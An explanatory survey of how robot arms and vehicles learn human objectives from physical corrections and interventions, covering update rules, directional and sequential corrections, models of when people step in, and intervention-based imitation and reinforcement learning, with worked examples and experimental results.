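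The robot looks for the best path under the new weights rather than copying the corrected path, so it may choose a path even lower than the one the person asked for.

The weight on length has also changed, from −1.0 to −0.95, although the person didn't mean to correct length. The lower path happened to be longer, and the rule treats every difference between the two paths as intentional. The arm will now penalize length slightly less on every trip, including trips where height doesn't matter. Ten corrections with the same feature difference would halve the penalty. Losey and colleagues also tried changing only the weight of the feature that moved most, which would have left the weight on length unchanged here.

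The size of such side effects depends on the units. If length were recorded in centimetres instead of metres, the difference would be 50 instead of 0.5, and the same α would change the weight on length by 5. Losey and colleagues therefore rescale the features so that all are equally sensitive.

### Ten people and a seven-joint arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on a real seven-joint robot arm. The ten participants were from the Berkeley community, and all had technical backgrounds. In one task the arm tilted a cup that it should have kept upright, in another it carried the cup too high above the table, and in a third it passed over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm that had only impedance control. Each trip took 15 seconds.

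People pushed the learning arm with significantly less total force and for less time, and its movements came closer to the desired ones. The F-statistics, which compare the difference between the two arms with the random variation in the data, were 86.3 for force, 75.5 for contact time and 21.9 for task cost, each with p < 0.0001. On a seven-point survey scale, participants' average rating of how well the arm understood them was 5.1 for the learning arm and 1.7 for the other arm, and their average rating for collaboration was 4.8 for the learning arm and 1.8 for the other.

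Participants found the learning arm no easier to predict than the impedance arm, rating it 4.7 against 4.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One said that after a hard enough push it would "seem to fall into another mode". This is understandable, since people can feel the spring of an impedance controller but can't see the learning arm's weights change. A second attempt at a task helped people slightly with the impedance arm but not with the learning arm.

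The test was an easy one for the method. The experimenters chose both the true objective and the features. The robot's reward contained only velocity and the one feature that needed correcting, so there was a single weight to learn. In the laptop task, for example, the robot could hardly have attributed the push to anything but the laptop. Task cost was also based only on the feature that needed correcting, so it would not have captured an unwanted change in speed. Because the robot in the comparison condition couldn't learn at all, the study is good evidence that learning from pushes beats ignoring them, but it doesn't show whether this rule is better than other ways of learning.

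### What the shortcuts cost

Losey and colleagues addressed part of that gap in simulation. A point robot carried a cup across a two-dimensional world, at first in a straight line. A simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table and guided the robot back whenever it strayed too far from the desired path. This world is small enough for a fuller solution that computes real Q-values and keeps a probability for each candidate θ. The researchers simplified the problem further by allowing only two candidates, one in which height mattered and one in which it didn't. They gave the first a starting probability of 10%.

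The fuller solution learned faster and needed correction at one fewer time step. When the simulated person chose pushes according to the noisily rational model, the normalised *regret* (the reward lost relative to the best possible behaviour) was 0.55 for the fuller solution and 0.62 for the fast rule. Losey and colleagues call that difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and impedance control.

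This is reassuring about only some of the shortcuts. The fuller solution was also a QMDP, which ignores the value of gathering information, so the comparison can't show what a robot loses by never testing its guesses. There was also only one unknown weight, so a correction could not change another feature's weight as it did in the example above.

In another simulation, Losey and colleagues tested whether the robot needs a reward function at all. They compared a robot that updated its reward weights with one that simply adopted the intended trajectory as its new plan, bending its path a little further with every push. The task was to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot that updated its weights followed the desired path by itself after four corrections. The other robot needed more corrections and more effort from the person because each push changed only the nearby stretch of path,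 while updating the weights let the robot replan the whole trip.

### The same rule in earlier work

Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that the update was not new in itself. It has the same form as a rule from *coactive learning*, in which a system proposes something and the user returns a slightly better version. Shivaswamy and Joachims developed the rule for search engines and film recommendations in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). If a user clicks on the second and fourth search results, the system can treat a ranking with those two at the top as the correction. The rule then adds the features of the improved ranking to the weights and subtracts those of the original.

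They also proved how well the rule works. Suppose each correction achieves at least a fraction κ of the improvement that was possible. Then after T rounds the average regret is at most

2B‖θ\*‖ / (κ√T)

where θ\* is the true list of weights and B is the largest size the list of features can have. Four times as many rounds halve the bound. Bad corrections add to it in proportion to how bad they are, so an occasional mistake isn't fatal. The guarantee is about how good the proposals are for the user. It does not say that the weights approach the true ones.

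Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied this approach to robot arms doing household chores and supermarket checkout. A user could move one point of a planned path, for instance to keep a knife away from flowers, or pick a better path from a ranked list. The robot used the correction the next time it planned. The main difference in the 2017 method is that it updates the weights during a trip and applies them to the rest of that trip.

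The rule is also close to one for learning from experts. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) look for costs under which the best plan imitates an expert's behaviour. Treating the corrected path as a new expert demonstration gives the same update, except that maximum margin planning adds a loss term. Bajcsy and colleagues added a derivation from the POMDP, which shows what a robot must assume about people for the rule to be a sensible response to a push.

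### Pushes that only make sense together

One of those assumptions, that the pushes are independent, fails when a person can't fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag somewhere else and doesn't want it squeezed or stretched, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm in the right direction but squeezes the bag, and the second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push separately from the second learns that squeezing the bag is acceptable.

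The robot can avoid this mistake by waiting until the end of the task and comparing the final path with the original, but then it can't improve during the task. The final path may also be a poor guide to what the person wants if they never managed to get everything right at the same time.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of corrections so far. For K pushes, the score under a candidate θ is

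D(θ) = Σ d^(K−i) R(ξᵢ; θ) − γ Σ ‖aᵢ‖²

where ξᵢ is the path after the i-th push, aᵢ is the force of that push, d sets how much the earlier paths count and γ sets the cost of effort. The intermediate paths count because people won't crush the groceries on the way to a good result, even if that would save them a push. The effort term counts because people don't make pointless corrections. If someone did not care about the shape of the bag, a push that only restored it would be wasted effort, so making that push is evidence that they do care.

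The probability of the sequence is then approximately

P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ)) / exp(D\*(θ))

D\*(θ) is the highest score anyone could have reached with K pushes if θ were their true reward. The robot therefore measures how close the person came to this best score under each candidate θ. This matters in the bag task because even the best sequence of pushes has to deform the bag a little. Finding D\* means searching over the timing and force of every push, which is too slow to do during the task, so Li and colleagues compute it in advance for a set of candidate rewards.

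Nine people tried this with two real robot arms, and each person made five sets of corrections. The robot had to identify which of three candidate rewards the experimenters had told the participants to want. It was right 82% of the time when it interpreted the sequence of pushes jointly, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so treating the pushes as independent did no better than chance.

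That task was chosen to make the independence assumption fail. In a simpler online experiment, in which 15 people steered simulated robots, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections when there was only one robot to correct, but less informative when there were two. The method also needs a short list of candidate rewards prepared beforehand, whereas the 2017 rule can move the weights to any values.

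### Using only the direction of a push

The 2017 rule also treats the size of a push as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose that in the worked example the person's true weights are (−0.12, −1.0), so they want the mug only slightly lower than the robot does. They are right to push down but push too far, and the corrected path again has totals of (5, 5.5). Under their true weights, this path scores −6.1, worse than the −5.96 of the path they were correcting. The rule assumes the corrected path is better and moves the weight on height to −0.4, more than three times its true value.

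Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, point out that overshooting gets harder to avoid as the robot improves, because only a tiny correction helps when its motion is nearly right. Their method uses only the direction of a correction. It assumes that a small step in that direction would raise the true reward, which holds for half of all possible directions, however close the robot's motion already is to the best one.

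Each correction rules out part of the weight space. The planned path was the best available under the old weights of (−0.1, −1.0), so at the margin, lowering the total height by one unit must add about 0.1 units of length. Otherwise the robot would already have moved lower or higher. A downward push means that going slightly lower is worth the extra length, so the true penalty on height must be more than a tenth of the true penalty on length. The robot can discard every pair of weights that violates this condition. The person's actual weights satisfy it, even though the person pushed too far.

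The old estimate has a ratio of exactly one tenth, so it lies on the boundary of the cut. This is true in general, because the planned path is always optimal for the current estimate. The robot can therefore choose where the next cut will pass, though not its angle, which depends on the person. An estimate near the edge of the remaining region might lead to a cut that removes only a sliver. Jin and colleagues place it at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. With r weights, every cut then removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, whatever direction the person chooses. The number of corrections needed is at most

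K = r × log(R/ε) / −log(1 − 1/r)

where R is the largest weight the robot considers at the start and ε is the desired accuracy. For a simulated pendulum with four weights this came to 55 corrections, and for a two-joint arm with five weights to 83.

In simulated corrections on the pendulum, the 2017 rule had two weaknesses. With corrections of one size, it learned quickly but overshot after about 30 rounds. Making them about a third smaller prevented the overshoot but slowed learning. At the larger sizes, the rule also settled on the wrong weights, even though the pendulum's motion approached the desired one. Jin and colleagues suspect that the wrong weights produced the same motion as the right ones. In that case, the pendulum moves as desired, but the robot hasn't recovered the true reward, and the difference could show up in a new task. Their own method found the true weights at every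 correction size.

They then asked 17 volunteers to teach two simulated robots with a keyboard: an arm that had to reach around an obstacle and a quadrotor that had to fly through a gate. Neither robot had any information about the obstacle or the gate.

| | Directional method | 2017-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: rounds that succeeded | 98% | 80% |
| Arm: corrections per success | 3.7 | 11.2 |
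| Quadrotor: rounds that succeeded | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per success | 3.3 | 12.2 |

People needed only three or four corrections, where the theory allows for dozens, because a round counted as a success once the robot completed the task. On the pendulum, too, the motion became correct in about half as many rounds as the reward weights did. A few corrections can produce good behaviour in one setting and still leave a wide range of rewards possible.

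The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older rule because participants set the size of a correction by how long they held down a key, and people have far less practice at that than at pushing an object with their hands. The advantage might be smaller on a real arm. Jin and colleagues did try their method on a real quadrotor, which one novice taught to fly through a gate with three corrections. On one attempt the quadrotor stopped itself just before hitting the gate, but it could still learn from the failure because the person had already corrected it.

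The robot never restores the weights it cuts, so a single push in the wrong direction can eliminate the true weights for good, just as a clumsy demonstration could in early inverse reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the robot average several corrections before each cut, so that only the average has to point the right way. The method also requires that the true weights lie inside the initial region and that the person keep steering towards the same motion. Someone who first guides the robot to the left of an obstacle and later to the right can make the method fail, even if neither correction is a mistake.

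Two later papers extend the idea. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) uses directional corrections to learn safety constraints, which are limits the robot must not cross, and tests this with people teaching a real robot arm to pour liquid. It also proves that the method can detect when no constraint the robot can consider fits the corrections. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with human error by asking people to compare pairs of motions and collecting their answers in batches. The robot uses voting within each batch to decide which candidate rewards to rule out, and does so conservatively so that a few false answers don't remove the true reward. In the paper's experiments, this did about as well as the best existing methods when all the answers were correct, and much better when many of them were wrong.

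## When do people step in, and how good are their corrections?

The update rules so far start from the push, but the person has usually been watching the arm for several seconds before touching it, and the fact that they waited is also evidence. Suppose the arm lifts the mug to 20 cm, then 30, then 40, and the person pushes it down at 50. Because they didn't push earlier, 30 cm was probably acceptable, although they may not have been paying attention.

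### Learning from being left alone

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treat a person's decision not to intervene as approval. They assume the person considers a certain set of situation and action combinations good enough. While the robot stays within that set, the person leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. Once the robot leaves the set, the person takes over, steers it back and hands back control.

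The robot learns a function Q(s, a) that scores action a in situation s. High scores are bad here, so the robot takes the action with the lowest score. Each stretch of a drive then gives a constraint, where B is a fixed threshold:

| Stretch of the drive | Constraint on the scores |
|---|---|
| The robot drives and the person does nothing | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| The robot drives, in the last moments before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B |
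| The person drives and chooses action a | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ |

The robot may not be able to satisfy every constraint at once, so it looks for the scores that break them by the smallest total amount. If B is 0 and an action that the person accepted has a score of 0.3, that adds 0.3 to the total. After every drive, the robot adds the new constraints to the old ones and refits the scores. An engineer has to decide how many time steps before each takeover to count as disapproved. Spencer and colleagues used the last 15, about 3 metres of driving, because their car planned that far ahead.

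Q resembles a value function, but it isn't derived from a reward function. The first two constraints determine which side of the threshold an action falls on, but not how much better one acceptable action is than another.

With Spencer and colleagues' method, a one-tenth-scale car supervised by a person learned to take a sharp right turn without collisions after 311 steps of human driving. HG-DAgger, an earlier method that copies the person's recoveries and discards everything else, needed only 223, but its steering was about 60% jerkier and the car wove from side to side. Most of its training data came from recoveries, which are often sharp turns away from a wall. Spencer and colleagues also construct a small decision problem in which a robot can imitate every recovery perfectly and still need rescuing on every attempt, because imitating recoveries doesn't teach it to avoid the situations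 that require them.

Treating silence as approval requires a consistent supervisor. The person in the car experiment had been trained to step in at about the same level of danger each time. In a simulated racing game, the researchers used a neural network as the expert, and it often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations. The car learned quickly at first but then stopped improving, because some bad situations were labeled "good enough". The expert's strictness also mattered. Stepping in too early kept the car from making instructive mistakes, and hardly ever stepping in gave it too little to learn from.

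Even a perfectly consistent supervisor may reveal little by staying silent. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. A lander that learned only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground, so the supervisor had no reason to stop it even though it never landed.

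One measure of how informative a supervisor is is the largest difference in true reward between any two policies that trigger as few interventions as possible. If the person steps in whenever the robot departs from the best action, only one policy qualifies, so the difference is zero. If the person only prevents one particular mistake, many policies qualify, including useless ones.

To fix this, they choose the policy closest to the robot's original policy, π₀, among those that avoid interventions. They prove that, in the limit, this is equivalent to giving the robot a reward of log π₀(a | s), plus the usual bonus for varied behaviour. With this method, the lander landed, and the method also worked with a wider range of supervisors. Where the absence of interventions doesn't settle what the robot should do, the method defaults to the original policy, so it depends on that policy having been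 roughly right.

### Modelling the decision to step in

The robot could get more out of silence if it knew what makes people act. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. They also have to decide before the robot hits the jar, so they act on what they expect it to do. Their model puts these factors together with the effort of intervening:

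P(intervene | s, a_h) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

Here Q is an ordinary value function, so higher values are better. a_h is the action the person would take, a_r is the action they expect from the robot, and c is the cost of intervening. E is the average over the person's *mental model* of the robot, meaning their beliefs about what it will do. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

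Suppose steering the arm away is worth 10 points and c is 3. If the jar is glass, the person expects the robot's own action to be worth 4, so they intervene with probability Φ(3), about 99.9%. If the jar is plastic, they expect the robot's action to be worth 9, and the probability drops to Φ(−2), about 2%.

The person chooses a_h according to the noisily rational model with β = 1, so the log-probabilities of two actions differ by exactly the difference in their values. This lets Korkmaz and Bıyık replace Q with the logarithm of the person's policy. The robot trains one neural network to represent that policy and another to represent the person's mental model. The networks also have to predict when the person will do nothing, so moments without a correction count as evidence too. After training, the robot keeps the policy and acts on it, without estimating a reward function.

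They tried this on a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. With one person supervising three attempts per round, the arm reached an 80% success rate after four rounds, while the imitation methods used for comparison hardly improved. Ten people then supervised the same task and intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than either a rule that always predicts no intervention or an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

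The paper's simulated results are weaker evidence because the artificial humans followed the same model that the method assumes. Korkmaz and Bıyık also didn't measure c but set it separately for each task, from 3 in a lander game to 150 in a button-pressing task. They acknowledge that the model depends only on the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover, and that it assumes the person's mental model of the robot is accurate.

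### What people do in practice

Methods that learn from corrections usually assume that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake, that they can tell when it is, and that they weigh the precision of a correction against the effort. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Yale tested these assumptions in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised a seven-joint arm as it made 64 placements of coloured blocks into matching holes. The arm was on course for the right hole 75% of the time for half the participants and 25% of the time for the other half. The researchers told everyone that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it actually followed prepared paths.

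People were more prone to give the competent arm unnecessary corrections (p = 0.0171), and they tended to withhold necessary ones from the incompetent arm (p < 0.0001). They may have tired of correcting the incompetent arm, since it needed help with 48 of its 64 placements. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent arm and miss its mistakes, and distrust the incompetent arm and correct it needlessly. The results better supported their assumption about effort, since more physical effort went with more precise corrections, although the strength of the link varied with the arm's style of movement.

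Any method that treats silence as approval becomes less reliable when people lose patience and correct fewer mistakes. Suppose a robot arm's planned placement has a 50% chance of being wrong, and people correct 5% of right placements and 90% of wrong ones. Silence then lowers the probability of a mistake to about 10%. If people have lost patience and correct only 60% of wrong placements, silence lowers it only to about 30%. An incompetent robot has the most to learn, but it should infer less from silence because people are more likely to have lost patience with it.

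Two later papers use data from 120 people in this experiment. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections from 7,435 placements. They trained a neural network to predict from the arm's motion whether and when the person would take hold of it. One version used seven features, including how directly the arm was heading for the right hole, how steady its velocity was and how early its motion revealed its destination. The other used only the measure of optimality from the noisily rational model. Over 200 random splits of the data, the seven-feature version predicted interventions better, particularly when late interventions were included.

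This is limited evidence against the single-feature model. The single feature measured only path length, so the comparison shows that people react to more than inefficiency. A noisily rational person who also cared about smooth or predictable motion could produce the same result. Path length was still useful, since removing it from the seven features made the predictions worse in three of the four data sets. The paper also concludes that people respond to the history of the motion and not just to its current state. That may be true, but comparing the two networks doesn't test it, because both could use the whole motion.

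*What the timing reveals.* The same paper asks whether timing helps to identify the hole that the person has in mind. Suppose the arm carries a block past the red hole and on towards the blue one. Someone who wants it in the blue hole has no reason to interfere, so the moment at which a hand arrives is evidence about the goal. Wang and colleagues combined the two sources of evidence like this:

P(goal | when, where) ∝ P(when | goal)^0.8 × P(where | goal)^0.2

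"Where" covers the point at which the person took hold of the gripper and the velocity with which they first moved it. For corrections that began in the first 90% of the planned motion, combining this with timing located the goal more accurately than using either alone. When the data also included corrections from the last tenth, adding timing made the estimate worse. People who wait that long often take hold right beside the hole, so the position of their hand already shows the goal. Once the robot knew where the person had let go, timing added nothing, whether the correction was early or late. On this task, timing could therefore help a robot guess the goal only while a correction is still under way.

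In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald used the same data to learn a value function, keeping only the corrections from the first 90% of the planned motion. That left 876, about a quarter of the total, because most people had waited until the arm was nearly finished.

Each correction gave the researchers comparisons from before and after the person stepped in. Before the intervention, the value should fall from each moment to the next. In a variant, it first rises to a peak and then falls. After the intervention, the person's path should have a higher value than the path it replaced. The researchers compared these two paths either as wholes or at 30 matched points.

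| Comparisons used | Error in inferring the goal | Error in forecasting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After: matched points | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steady fall | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak, then drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The goal error is a KL divergence, which is 0 when the inferred probabilities match the target. Comparisons from after the intervention were best for identifying the goal, and those from before it were best for predicting when the person would step in. Combining the best of each did well at both tasks, but not significantly better than the best single kind of comparison at either. The combination beat a version of Korkmaz and Bıyık's model adapted to these data. All these value functions were small neural networks. Weighted sums of the same features, the form that most correction methods use for the reward, did much worse,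 with goal errors of at least 1.57.

Wang and Fitzgerald wanted to learn what people value, but nobody can observe a person's value function, so they scored the method indirectly on two things with known answers, the right hole and the moment of intervention. Training used the position of the right hole as its target, so a low goal error partly reflects what the researchers taught the network. The timing forecasts covered only motions that somebody interrupted. A value function could pass both tests and still rank two successful placements in the wrong order. A stricter test, which they leave to future work, would be to let a robot act on the learned values and count the corrections it still needs.

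### How good is a correction?

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied harder tasks than putting a block in a hole, which leaves little room for a bad correction. Eight people supervised simulated robots that were learning three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 time steps. They watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse. To judge what the people did, the researchers trained a reference value function for each task, which estimates how quickly the robot can finish from a given situation (V\*) or after a given action (Q\*).

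By this measure, the robot's individual actions were about as good at the moments when people intervened as at other times. What differed was its recent progress:

progress = V\*(now) − V\*(k steps ago)

People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed. The researchers modeled this with a rule that makes an intervention more likely when progress over k steps falls below a threshold. The best fit had k = 9 and a threshold of −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, the robot must lose progress, not just stall, before the fitted rule makes an intervention more likely.

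On data held back for testing, the progress rule caught 61% of interventions. A rule modelled on *RLIF* (2023), in which the person reacts to a single action that falls too far short of a reference, caught 45%. Progress clearly matters, but when the progress rule predicted an intervention, it was right only 17.5% of the time, against 11% for the single-action rule and 8% for random guessing.

The instructions may also have contributed to the finding. In the paper's description of the protocol, participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress", which may be what the researchers asked them to do.

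The corrections were often poor. On average, a corrective action left the robot needing 3.16 times as many steps to finish as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for the actions in people's full demonstrations. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it had been when the takeover began. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

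These figures measure skill at the task, not how well a correction expresses what someone wants. Q\* counts only the speed of success, so moving slowly near something fragile would count against the person. The mouse didn't let people rotate the gripper, which may have made them clumsier. People also sometimes favoured a different solution from the one the robot eventually settled on, such as grasping an object from the other side.

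A person may step in at the right moment even if their correction is bad. *RLIF* allows for a supervisor who is better at judging the robot's behavior than at controlling it, such as someone who can see that the robot is about to miss the hole but can't steer the peg in either. The timing of that person's intervention is more trustworthy than the motion that follows.

### Using corrections as hints

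If corrections are this unreliable, a robot that copies them closely will inherit their faults. Teegavarapu and colleagues use them to guide *exploration* instead, meaning that the robot tries the things people did and then finds out whether they work. It receives an ordinary reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus b for each action that a person took during a takeover. It learns two value estimates by moving them towards these targets:

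Q_task(s, a) → r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)
Q_opt(s, a) → r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The bonus b is zero for the robot's own actions. The robot uses the optimistic estimate, Q_opt, to improve its policy. Both estimates use Q_task to value future steps, so the bonus counts only toward the corrected action.

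With a single estimate, the bonus would also raise the value of earlier actions, including those that got the robot stuck. Suppose b is 0.025, γ is 0.99 and a person steers the robot for 40 steps after it gets stuck. After discounting, the bonuses add up to about 0.83, so getting stuck would look nearly as good as earning a reward of 1 for finishing the task. In a small grid world, a robot with a single estimate did end up stuck, while the one with two found the goal.

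The bonus affects the policy less as interventions become rarer. Another term encourages the robot to copy the corrections, but weakly enough that the task reward can override it.

On a real arm, with one person supervising, the method learned to drop a pen into a bowl, undo a shirt button and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the methods it was compared with, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. The researchers then used it to improve a pretrained policy on a two-armed robot:

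| | Teegavarapu and colleagues' method | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle into backpack pocket: success in 30 attempts | 50% | 0% |
| Bottle: training steps under human control | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans: success in 10 attempts | 70% | 30% |
| Pouring: training steps under human control | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The difference on the backpack task is unlikely to be due to chance in the test attempts, but seven successes out of ten against three could easily be luck. The evidence about people is also limited, because all eight participants in the first study already knew how to operate a robot remotely, and only four people took part in the later comparison of six learning methods in simulation. Methods that simply imitate the corrections were competitive when the simulated supervisors were flawless, so the advantage over them depends on people being as fallible as the first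 study suggests.

This approach also does not infer what the person wants. An engineer still has to write a reward for success, and the corrections only speed up the search for a policy that obtains it. If that reward ignores how high the robot carries a mug, a person who pushes the mug down will influence the robot's behaviour for a while but will not change the reward.

### When the person is teaching

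The Yale participants believed that the arm was learning from them, and those in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues were supervising robots in training. Knowing that a robot is learning can change how a sensible person acts, as with the gymnastics coach in Dragan's comparison. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect by treating the person and the robot as two players who share one reward function that only the person knows.

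In their example, the person first chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Take someone with θ = 0.49, who likes staples very slightly more. If they perform the task as well as they can, they make two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot infers that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, for a total of 46.9. If they make one of each instead, they earn only 1 point, but a robot that expects to be taught will conclude that they like both about equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. Teaching is better for anyone whose θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

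This works only if the robot interprets the action as the person meant it. If the person above makes two staples because that is their best move, a robot that expects the person to be teaching will infer a stronger preference for staples than they have.

A correction can also be meant to teach. Someone who wants the mug at 20 cm may push it down to 10 cm to show the robot that it should be lower. They may also correct a harmless mistake now to prevent a serious one later. Teaching could be one reason people gave the competent arm at Yale unnecessary corrections, but misjudgement could also explain them. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would need a second group who believed the arm was not learning.

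### How well does the noisily rational model fit?

These experiments support the model's most basic assumption, that people tend to choose better actions. Human corrections were better than the robot's actions more often than not, and inefficient motion helps predict when people will step in. The link between effort and precision also fits the effort penalty in Bajcsy and colleagues' observation model.

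How strongly people favor better actions is less certain. If each correction were a choice between only the person's action and the robot's, a 51.8% success rate would mean that β times the difference in reward is 0.07, and a 69.9% rate would mean it is 0.84. If the typical difference in reward were the same, β would have to vary twelvefold. A robot that uses one high β for everyone will be overconfident about some people's corrections, which is a practical reason to follow Ghosal and colleagues' advice to underestimate β rather than overestimate it.

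The experiments contradict the assumption that people's errors are random noise around a fixed standard. At Yale, the errors depended on the robot's track record, so collecting more corrections from the same people wouldn't average them out. A more detailed model doesn't necessarily help. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, someone who expects less of the robot should intervene more often, yet people withheld necessary corrections from the incompetent arm. The formula would fit that result only if its penalty for intervening rose as the robot's failures increased.

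The data on stalled progress are evidence against models in which people react only to the robot's current action. The noisily rational formula doesn't require that assumption, because the person's options in it can be whole stretches of motion, including waiting a little longer before stepping in. To use it that way, a designer has to give the robot a memory of what the person has been watching.

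The weakest assumption is that the corrected motion is better than the one it replaced. The update rule from the mug experiments makes this assumption for every push. If the robots in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues had used such a rule to learn how to finish quickly, it would have ranked the worse action above the better one in 30% to 48% of corrections.

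## Do robots that learn on the job recover a reward?

Most of them don't. The mug arm's update rule turns each push into new reward weights, so a bad push produces bad weights. Most recent robots that learn from interventions change the policy directly instead. They often get much better at the task without estimating what the person correcting them values. Many do use a reward, but usually one that somebody wrote, such as a label for whether each attempt succeeded.

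### Copying the correction

The simplest way to use a correction is *imitation learning*, which trains a network to output whatever action a person took in each situation. A robot that has seen only complete demonstrations has no examples of recovering from a mistake, so its errors compound once it drifts off the demonstrated path. An older algorithm called DAgger lets the robot do some of the driving and records what an expert would have done in the situations it reaches, but control switches between the robot and the expert at random. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this makes people drive worse, because a steering wheel that works only some of the time feels as if it lags.

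In HG-DAgger, the person takes over when the robot looks unsafe and keeps full control until they hand it back. The robot stores only the actions the person took during takeovers, adds them to the original demonstrations and retrains. Kelly and colleagues taught a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, starting with 10,000 recorded human actions and adding about 2,000 in each of five rounds. They then tested a real car among simulated obstacles. With HG-DAgger, it never collided or left the road, whereas with plain imitation it collided once and left the road six times. They caution that the test was too small to be statistically convincing.

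Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, keep the robot's own actions as well. Their system, Sirius, treats interventions as a sign of how much the person trusts the robot, and uses them to weight each recorded step in training. Interventions get half of the total weight, however rare they are. The 15 steps before each intervention get none, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already going wrong. Demonstrations are weighted by their share of the data, and the robot's other steps get the remaining weight.

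Suppose the data consist of 15% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% steps just before an intervention and 70% other robot steps. Each step's weight is its class's target share divided by its actual share. An intervention step has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, a demonstration step has a weight of 1, and one of the other robot steps has a weight of 0.35/0.7 = 0.5.

Liu and colleagues started with 30 to 80 demonstrations per task and ran three rounds of supervised work. Their system, Sirius, beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and by 27% on a real arm that inserted gears and packed coffee pods. Each task had only one human operator, so the results may depend on that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

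Both methods can teach a robot to recover only in situations where someone has taken over. A careful supervisor takes over well before a crash, so the robot gets no examples from closer to the barrier. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with forecasts. A program predicts the next second of driving, assuming the robot repeats its current action, and shows the predicted path to the supervisor. If the supervisor intervenes, the method records that their action a⁺ is better than the robot's action a⁻, both now and in the next few predicted situations. It trains the policy to copy the person's actions and also to minimise

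−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in situation s. This is the noisily rational model with two options, except that the logarithm of the policy's own probability takes the place of the reward. The robot can therefore learn from preferences without a separate reward function.

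With a real person supervising a simulated car, the method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, of which the person drove 2,900. The best competing method reached 46%, with the person driving 4,900 steps. Spencer and colleagues' method, which did well on a small real car, reached 1%. Extending each preference from two predicted steps to four improved performance, but extending it much further reduced it, because steering that avoids a crash now may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, and they assume the supervisor always knows and performs the best correction.

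If a person takes over to keep a mug low, all three methods train the robot to move similarly in similar situations, but they don't infer whether the person cared about the mug's height, its speed or the angle of the wrist.

### Treating the intervention as a penalty

Some corrections aren't worth copying. *RLIF* gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision that the car should have acted much earlier to avoid.

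RLIF therefore gives the robot a reward of −1 for its last step before an intervention and 0 for every other step. It stores the whole drive, including the person's actions, and applies ordinary reinforcement learning, which also lowers the value of earlier decisions that made the emergency likely. If an action leads to one intervention n steps later, its value is −γⁿ, where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.99, that is −0.90 for an intervention 10 steps away and −0.37 for one 100 steps away.

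On average, the method did two to three times as well as the best variants of DAgger, and its advantage grew as the supervisors got worse at controlling the robot themselves. But in one simulated set-up, the supervisor intervened about 95% of the time when the robot's action was bad enough, and real people are less consistent. The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm, with a person using a 3D mouse to intervene.

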